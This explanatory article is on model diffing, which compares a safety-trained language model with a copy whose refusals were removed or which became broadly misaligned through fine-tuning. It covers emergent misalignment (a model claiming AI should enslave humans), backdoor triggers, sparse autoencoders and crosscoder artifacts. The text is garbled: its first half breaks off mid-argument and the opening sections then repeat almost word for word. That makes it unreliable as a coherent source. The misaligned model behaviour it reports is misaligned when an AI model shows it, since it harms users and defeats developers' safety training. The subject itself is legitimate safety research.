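# Model diffing between safety-aligned and fine-tuning-attacked language models

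## Comparing a safety-trained model with its attacked copy

Model diffing compares the internals of two related neural networks. Researchers run both networks on the same text, record the intermediate values each computes, and look for concepts that the networks represent or use differently. In AI safety, the pair is often a safety-trained chat model and a copy that further, usually brief, training has made harmful. The original is called the aligned model and the copy is called the attacked model, even when the harm was an unintended side effect of the training.

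Comparing the two models is attractive because they have so much in common that a list of their differences should be far shorter than a full description of either one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that further training leaves a model's weights very close to their earlier values and mostly adjusts abilities the model already had.

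The name "model diffing" comes from programming, where people review an update by reading only its "diff", the list of lines that changed. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), described model diffing as a research direction of OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah then led. The aim was to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changed during training. Anthropic's interpretability team popularized the phrase in 2024, according to the LessWrong tag page *Model Diffing*, which also records a narrower meaning, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

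### What safety training adds and fine-tuning removes

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists the usual steps: instruction tuning, which trains on requests paired with good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer; and direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train on the same kind of preferences. To teach refusal, developers train on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model picks up cues in those requests, some of them harmless, and that this is why safety-trained models also refuse innocent questions that contain them.

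Fine-tuning is more training of the same model, often on a few thousand examples of one narrow task. Each step changes the weights a little to make the answers in the new data more probable. This objective doesn't reward the model for keeping its old refusals. If the new data show an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model quickly loses its refusals, and they can weaken even when the data are harmless. Fine-tuning also takes little compute with a method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so a small team can do it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a fine-tuning attack broadly, as any manipulation of the data, the weight updates, the add-ons or the training interface that moves a model's behaviour outside its expected safety boundaries.

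Fine-tuning attacks damage models in different ways, and a diff that detects one kind of damage can easily miss another. The simplest kind is lost refusal, where the attacked model answers harmful requests that the aligned model would have declined but remains much the same assistant on ordinary questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested models of this sort in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* and did not find the wider bad behaviour that the paper focuses on.

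Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole that it didn't mention. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Models trained on insecure code still typically refused explicitly harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is nearly the reverse of lost refusal. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the intent the assistant seems to have in the training data matters more than the content of its answers.

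Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. It also appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so the result of a diff may depend on which checkpoint is compared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a case should count only if fine-tuning caused the increase in misbehavior, the prompts and the bad content both lie outside the training domain, and the change is more than a loss of ability. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior misbehaved in quite different ways, which is one reason to measure more than the rate.

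A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Li and colleagues note that triggers have expanded from single tokens to long templates, topics and even switches of language, so a trigger can be a general pattern in the input rather than a specific string. Backdoors can overlap with the other kinds of damage. For instance, Betley and colleagues trained models whose emergent misalignment showed only when a trigger was present.

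### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. Most diffing work uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

A feature is a concept or property that the model represents, usually taken to be a direction in activation space. If the unit vector $d$ represents "this request is harmful", its dot product with an activation $h$ measures roughly how strongly the model registers harmfulness at that token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this picture as a useful approximation and cites a fair number of counterexamples. It also requires that a feature be more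 than readable from the activations, in that changing it should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

The standard reason for not reading the 4,096 numbers one at a time is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Each number would then carry a bit of many unrelated features. Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established this for large language models, and new work challenged it further in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what individual neurons add to the residual stream and found one adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.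 If they are right, some diffs could compare the two models neuron by neuron without extra tools, though the best-known experiments on attacked models use a learned dictionary.

That dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. In the plain form that *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) sets out, it works like this:

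$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W_e$, adds a constant vector $b_e$ and sets every negative result to zero. This gives the sparse code $z$. The decoder then uses $z$ to build $\hat h$, an approximate copy of the original activation. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

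The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second adds up the entries of $z$, which penalizes the network for using many of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Counting the non-zero entries would be more direct, but a count gives gradient descent almost no signal. Shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate would lower the penalty without reducing the number of entries used, so designers usually fix the length of those columns at one.

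Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and its column in $W_d$ is the direction it adds. One public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation, and keeps around 64 of them active per token. To interpret a latent, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a label, such as "refusal" or "sarcastic tone". The label is a guess, and the latent itself may not accurately capture a feature of the model.

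Researchers use steering to test a guess about what a latent does. As the model generates text, they replace each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength; a negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. If steering along a "sarcasm" direction makes the aligned model sarcastic, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that steering along one direction may disturb several features at once, and that the behaviour can change through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

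### What counts as a change

Suppose a concept has direction $d$ in the aligned model and direction $d'$ in the attacked model, and that its strength varies from token to token. The possible changes are then:

- The feature *appears* if the attacked model has a direction that tracks the concept and affects behaviour, and the aligned model has no such direction. It *vanishes* in the opposite case.
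- It *strengthens* or *weakens* if both models have it in the same direction and its average strength on the same text goes up or down.
- It *turns* if both models have it but $d$ and $d'$ point different ways, so that the cosine of the angle between them is clearly below 1.

Of these changes, the appearance of a new feature is the hardest to show, because it requires proof that the feature was absent before, and a dictionary may have missed it. The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning strengthens existing features rather than creating new ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions, tied to the kind of character the model voices, that existed before any fine-tuning. Adding them to the untouched model's activations produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning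 cut the resulting misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons and similarly report, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining.

A feature whose direction has turned can be mistaken for a weakened or new one. If a feature turns by 60 degrees and keeps its full strength, its projection on the old direction falls by half, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The feature would then tend to look weaker in an SAE trained on the aligned model, and might look new in one trained from scratch on the attacked model. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet tell a new feature from an old one represented differently, and advise treating every "exclusive" feature as a hypothesis. The warning also applies to crosscoders, which learn one shared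 dictionary for both models.

A latent's average activation can also change without any change in the feature itself. This average is the share of tokens on which the latent is active multiplied by its mean strength on those tokens. Suppose a refusal latent in the aligned model is active on 40% of tokens at a mean strength of 5, which gives an average of 2.0. If the average is 0.5 in the attacked model, the latent could be active on 10% of tokens at the old strength, or on 40% of tokens at a quarter of it. The latent's direction does not have to change in either case, so the attacked model may represent refusal exactly as before but activate it less often or less strongly.

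A list of latents can also miss cases where a feature stays the same but later layers stop acting on it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such a case. At the last token of the request, a simple classifier built on the aligned model's activations still separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned copy, including copies that complied with most harmful requests. Its score never fell below 0.9987, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the last formatting token between the request and the answer, the classifier's reading did change, and it changed more in copies that had lost more of their refusal. Comparing the two models only at the end of the request would therefore have suggested that little had changed.

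### Matched prompts and a benign control

Both models should process the same prompts, because activations depend on the text at least as much as on the model. If each model processes its own answers and the attacked model's answers are sarcastic, a sarcasm latent will activate more simply because the text contains more sarcasm.

Identical prompts do not remove a second confusion. Any fine-tuning changes a model: train it on medical questions and features for medicine, advice and answer length may all move, whether the advice is good or bad. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, deal with this by fine-tuning the aligned model twice, once on subtly harmful advice and once on sound advice from the same domain. The second copy is the benign control. They run both copies on the same 44 prompts and compute an activation shift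 for each latent $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{attacked}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the latent's activation averaged over tokens and prompts. Effects common to both rounds of training cancel. At most 0.42% of the control models' answers were misaligned, compared with 17% to 35% for the attacked models.

An invented example shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Take two latents, one for refusal and one for role-play, with these made-up average activations:

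| Latent (invented figures) | Aligned model | Benign control | Attacked model | Shift from aligned model | Shift from benign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Role-play | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The role-play latent triples from the aligned model to the attacked copy, but two thirds of that rise also occurs in the control, so harmless training in the same domain can explain most of it. A much larger share of the fall in refusal remains after subtracting the change in the control.

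Even so, I would not throw away the first set of shifts.

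## Comparing a safety-trained model with its attacked copy

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two related neural networks. Researchers run both networks on the same text, record the numbers each computes on the way to its output, and look for concepts that the two networks represent or use differently. In AI safety, the pair is often a safety-trained chat model and a copy that further, usually short, training has made harmful. The original is called the aligned model, and the copy is called the attacked model even if the harm was an unintended side effect of the further training.

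Comparing the two models is attractive because they have so much in common that a list of their differences should be far shorter than a full account of either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reviews earlier work in which further training changed a model's weights very little and mostly adjusted abilities the model already had.

The name "model diffing" comes from programming, where a "diff" lists the lines changed by an update so that programmers can review only those lines. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described model diffing as a research direction of OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah then led. The team aimed to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changed during training. According to the LessWrong tag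 page *Model Diffing*, Anthropic's interpretability team popularized the phrase in 2024. The page also records a narrower meaning, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

### What safety training adds and fine-tuning removes

A pretrained language model has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists the usual steps: instruction tuning, which trains on requests paired with good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer; and direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train on the same kind of preferences. To teach refusal, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal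 Triggers*, argue that the model picks up cues in those requests, some of them harmless, and that this is why safety-trained models also refuse innocent questions containing the same cues.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training, often on a few thousand examples of one narrow task. Each step changes the weights a little to make the answers in the new data more probable. This objective does not reward the model for keeping its old refusals. Even a small amount of data showing an assistant complying with harmful requests can seriously weaken them, and harmless data can weaken them too. A small team can fine-tune a model with little compute by using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a fine-tuning attack broadly, as any manipulation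 of the data, the weight updates, the add-ons or the training interface that moves a model's behaviour outside its expected safety boundaries.

Fine-tuning attacks can cause several kinds of damage, and a diff that finds one can easily miss another. The simplest is lost refusal, where the attacked model answers harmful requests that the aligned model would have declined but behaves much the same on ordinary questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested models of this sort in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* and did not find the broad misalignment that their paper describes.

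That wider behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole that it did not mention. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Models trained on insecure code still typically refused explicitly harmful requests, so this is close to the reverse of lost refusal. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the model generalizes from the intent the assistant seems to have in the training data, as well as from the content of its answers.

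Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect also appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so the result of a diff may depend on which checkpoint is used. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes three criteria for identifying the effect: fine-tuning must have caused the increase in misbehavior, the prompts and the bad content must both lie outside the training domain, and the change must be more than a loss of ability. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior differed considerably in how they misbehaved, which is one reason to measure more than the rate.

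A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, then produces the harmful behaviour the attacker trained into it. Li and colleagues note that triggers have grown from single tokens to long templates, topics and cues that work across languages, so "pattern" now describes a trigger better than "password". Backdoors can overlap with the other kinds of damage. For instance, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce models whose misalignment shows only when a trigger is present.

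### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. Most diffing work uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

A feature is a concept or property that the model represents, usually taken to be a direction in activation space. If the unit vector $d$ represents "this request is harmful", its dot product with the activation $h$ at a token measures roughly how strongly the model represents harmfulness there. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this picture as a useful approximation and cite a fair number of counterexamples. They also expect that changing a feature should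 change the associated behaviour.

The standard reason for not reading the 4,096 numbers one at a time is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Each number then carries a bit of many unrelated features. Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established this for large language models, and the hypothesis was challenged further in late 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what individual neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If these papers are right, some diffs could compare the two models neuron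 by neuron, without extra tools. Much of the work on attacked models nevertheless uses a learned dictionary.

That dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. In the plain form that *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) sets out, it works like this:

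$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W_e$, adds a constant vector $b_e$ and sets every negative result to zero. This gives the sparse code $z$. The decoder then uses $z$ to build $\hat h$, an approximate copy of the original activation. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

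The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term penalizes the network for using many entries of $z$ by adding them up, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Counting the non-zero entries would be more direct, but a count gives gradient descent almost no signal. Shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate would reduce the penalty without reducing the number of entries used, so designers usually fix the length of those columns at one.

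Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and its column in $W_d$ is the direction it adds. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) uses a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with about 131,000 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation. Around 64 of them are active on a given token. To interpret a latent, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a label, such as "refusal" or "sarcastic tone". The label is a guess, and the latent itself may not accurately capture a feature of the model.

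Researchers test the guess by steering the model. While it writes, they replace each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength; a negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. If pushing along a "sarcasm" direction makes the aligned model sarcastic, the direction has some causal effect on the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a push along one direction may disturb several features at once, and that the behaviour can change through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

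### What counts as a change

Suppose a concept has direction $d$ in the aligned model and direction $d'$ in the attacked model, and that its strength varies from token to token. The possible changes are then:

- The feature *appears* if the attacked model has a direction that tracks the concept and affects behaviour, and the aligned model has no such direction. It *vanishes* in the opposite case.
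- It *strengthens* or *weakens* if both models have it in the same direction and its average strength on the same text goes up or down.
- It *turns* if both models have it but $d$ and $d'$ point different ways, so that the cosine of the angle between them is clearly below 1.

Appearing is the hardest of these to show, because it requires proof that something was absent before, and a dictionary may have missed it. For emergent misalignment, the evidence leans towards strengthening. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions, tied to the kind of character the model voices, that existed before fine-tuning. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the resulting misalignment from 27.7% to zero. A comparison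 of individual neurons also supports strengthening. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining.

A feature that changes direction can be mistaken for one that has weakened or for a new one. If a feature rotates by 60 degrees and keeps its full strength, its projection on the old direction falls by half, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. An SAE trained on the aligned model would tend to show the feature as weakened, while an SAE trained afresh on the attacked model might list it as new. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a new feature from an old one in a new direction, and they advise treating every "exclusive" feature as a hypothesis. The warning also applies to crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models.

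A latent's average activation can change even if the feature it represents does not. This average is the share of tokens on which the latent is active multiplied by its mean strength on those tokens. Suppose a refusal latent is active on 40% of tokens at a mean strength of 5 in the aligned model, for an average of 2.0. If the average falls to 0.5 in the attacked model, the latent could be active on 10% of tokens at the old strength, or on 40% of tokens at a quarter of it. Neither change requires the latent's direction to move, so the attacked model may represent refusal exactly as before but activate it less often or less strongly.

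Fine-tuning may also leave a feature unchanged while later stages of the computation stop using it, which a list of latents can miss altogether. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes what looks like such a case. At the last token of the request, a simple classifier built on the aligned model's activations still separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned copy, including copies that complied with most harmful requests. Its score never fell below 0.9987, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reading did change at the last formatting token before the answer, and it changed more in the copies that had lost more of their refusal. Comparing the models only at the end of the request would have missed this change.

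### Matched prompts and a benign control

Activations depend on both the model and the text it processes. If each model processes its own answers, and the attacked model's answers are sarcastic, a sarcasm latent's activation will rise just because the text contains more sarcasm. Both models should therefore process the same prompts.

Identical prompts do not remove a second confusion. Any fine-tuning changes a model: train it on medical questions and features for medicine, advice and answer length may all move, whether the advice is good or bad. Vetter and colleagues deal with this by fine-tuning the aligned model twice, once on subtly harmful advice and once on sound advice from the same domain. The second copy is the benign control. They run both copies on the same 44 prompts and compute an activation shift for each latent $i$:

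$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{attacked}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the latent's activation averaged over tokens and prompts. Effects common to both rounds of training cancel. The controls behaved as they should, with at most 0.42% of their answers misaligned, compared with 17% to 35% for the attacked models.

An invented example shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Take two latents, one for refusal and one for role-play, with these made-up average activations:

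| Latent (invented figures) | Aligned model | Benign control | Attacked model | Shift from aligned model | Shift from benign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Role-play | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Harmless training in the same domain can explain most of the rise in the role-play latent. The latent triples from the aligned model to the attacked copy, but two thirds of that rise also occurs in the control. A much larger share of the fall in refusal remains after subtracting the control's change.

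Even so, the shifts from the aligned model are worth keeping. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so the control's drop of 0.4 may be real damage that subtraction would hide. The control is the right reference for measuring the effect of the bad data, but a fine-tuned model should be compared with the aligned model to tell whether it has become less safe.

A control also has to match the harmful data in superficial features such as response length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misaligned and aligned fine-tuning. The models seemed to recover their good behaviour very fast, but most of that speed disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in response length. If the harmful answers in a diffing experiment are shorter than the sound ones, latents that track length will remain after the subtraction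 and look like effects of the harmful content.

### Explaining a known harm and finding an unknown one

Some diffs start from a known harm, such as an attacked model giving vicious advice, and researchers want to find what changed inside the model. They can pick prompts that bring out the behaviour, as Vetter and colleagues did with their set of 44, and they can test a suspect latent by steering with it and counting the bad answers. Researchers found the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o through work of this kind.

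In other cases, the auditor has only two models and a suspicion. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that diffing is useful here because a standard evaluation tests only for what its designers thought of, while a diff might reveal a change that nobody was looking for. But the work is much harder, because an auditor who doesn't know what the fine-tuning data were cannot easily build a benign control and has no count of bad answers to check a latent against. The auditor also has to choose prompts partly by guesswork. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that when a change is subtle and depends on context, finding it in a model's outputs means searching for the possibly rare situations that set it off. If the change is a backdoor, the auditor's prompts may never include the trigger.

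## Refusal features in Gemma 2: how crosscoders work and mislead

The refusals that an attack removes come from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Researchers can study that round too, by comparing a pretrained model with its chat version and looking for features that only the chat version has. One closely studied pair is Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version, which is the aligned model here. Chat training teaches a model to converse and follow instructions as well as to refuse, so a diff of this pair includes changes from all three, and many of the differences are unrelated to safety.

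The usual tool for this comparison is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as preliminary work at Anthropic. Crosscoders give a very readable picture of what fine-tuning added, but the picture from the original version is largely wrong.

### One code, two decoders

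Training starts from paired activations: for each token of the same text, $h^{\text{pre}}$ from the pretrained model and $h^{\text{chat}}$ from the chat model, both at one layer. The encoder reads both and computes a single number for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{pre}} \cdot h^{\text{pre}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

These numbers are the shared code. A latent has one strength per token, which applies to both models. The decoders are separate, so each latent has one direction for the pretrained model and another for the chat model:

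$$\hat h^{\text{pre}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{pre}} + b^{\text{pre}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Training then minimizes a joint loss, which adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty for using many latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{pre}} - \hat h^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{pre}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

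As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty is an L1 penalty, meaning that it sums magnitudes. The decoder lengths can vary, however, because the penalty includes them. These lengths are informative because if a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its decoder for the pretrained model has no use and should shrink to zero.

The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{pre}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert}$$

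The fine-tuned model always goes in the numerator. Here that is the chat model, and in a comparison between an aligned model and its attacked copy, it is the attacked model. A value near 1 marks a latent specific to the fine-tuned model, a value near 0 marks one specific to the earlier model, and 0.5 means the latent's two decoder vectors are equally long.

Here is an invented example with activations of only two numbers. On some token, a cooking latent is active at strength 2 and a refusal latent at strength 3. The cooking latent has the direction $(1, 0)$ in both models. The refusal latent has the direction $(0, 0.25)$ in the pretrained model and $(0, 1)$ in the chat model. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

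$$\hat h^{\text{pre}} = 2(1,0) + 3(0,0.25) = (2,\ 0.75), \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = 2(1,0) + 3(0,1) = (2,\ 3).$$

The cooking latent has a relative decoder norm of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, and the refusal latent has $1/(0.25+1) = 0.8$. In this example, the pretrained model also represents refusal, at a quarter of the strength.

Published values may not be comparable, because papers use different formulas under similar names. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the two decoder lengths by the longer one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. This formula agrees with $r_j$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, but gives 0.875 instead of 0.8 for the refusal latent described above. The paper calls a latent "chat-only" if its value is at least 0.9, or about 0.83 in terms of $r_j$, which means the chat decoder is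 at least five times as long as the pretrained one.

Lindsey and colleagues obtained the first results by using a crosscoder of one million latents to compare the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained version. The latents' relative norms fell into three distinct clusters, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, where about 225 of 16,384 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the pretrained model. The model-specific clusters seemed to represent concepts that fine-tuning had added or deleted.

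Model-specific latents were already in doubt because most of those found in Claude were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text. They reproduced the effect with artificial data when latents were scarce, but it disappeared when the dictionary had far more latents than there were true features. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific latent has to cover more material to be as useful in a small dictionary.

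### How a shared feature comes to look new

Minder and colleagues identified two faults caused by the L1 penalty. Either can make a latent look specific to the chat model when the pretrained model has the feature too.

The first is complete shrinkage, where the penalty erases the weaker of two real contributions. In the example, the refusal feature contributes 3 to the chat activation and 0.75 to the pretrained one. Let $t$ be the true contribution in one model and $c$ the contribution the crosscoder assigns. That model's share of the loss is $(t-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = t - \lambda/2$, or at zero if this is negative. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the penalty takes 0.75 off each contribution, so the chat contribution falls from 3 to 2.25 and the pretrained one from 0.75 to 0. The relative decoder norm rises from 0.8 to 1, so fine-tuning appears to have created a feature that it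 only strengthened.

Penalizing the length of the two decoders stacked into one long vector would avoid this, because the pull on the shorter decoder would fade as it approached zero. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that this penalty does not produce exclusive latents. Adding the two lengths separately produces them by pushing useless decoders to zero, but it pushes weak, useful decoders to zero as well.

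The second fault is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction and at the same strength, 3, and that all decoders have length 1. A single shared latent has a sparsity penalty of $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. Two latents, one with only a chat decoder and one with only a pretrained decoder, have the same total penalty, $3 \times (1 + 0) + 3 \times (0 + 1) = 6$. They also reconstruct both activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the two separate latents, a reader of the dictionary would find a "new" concept in the chat model and a "deleted" one in the pretrained model, even though both models represent the same concept.

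With real features, the two models may use the same concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. An accurate dictionary would need three latents: one for tokens where both models use the concept, and one for each model's tokens where the other doesn't use it. The two-latent solution has the same loss and takes up less of the dictionary.

Both faults occur in practice. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a pretrained-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were strongly active on mostly different text, while in others they overlapped substantially. The pairs with little overlap may reflect a real change in where the model uses a concept, but they are poor evidence that fine-tuning created a new concept.

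### Latent Scaling, a test for false novelty

To test a supposedly chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues ignore its pretrained decoder, which the penalty may have erased, and ask how well its chat direction explains the pretrained activations. They call the method Latent Scaling. For each latent, they find the multiplier that gives the best fit over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{pre}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{pre}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

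This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, so it has an exact solution:

$$\beta_j^{\text{pre}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{pre}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{pre}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the pretrained model lacks the feature on the tokens where the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it at equal strength. Values in between are ambiguous in the same way as a change in average activation. A ratio of 0.25 could mean the pretrained model has the feature at a quarter of the strength on all of these tokens, or at full strength on a quarter of them.

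The overall ratio does not separate the two faults, so they compute two more:

- The *error ratio* uses what remains of each activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. Shrinkage leaves the feature in this remainder. In the example above, the remainders are 0.75 and 3, which gives a ratio of 0.25.
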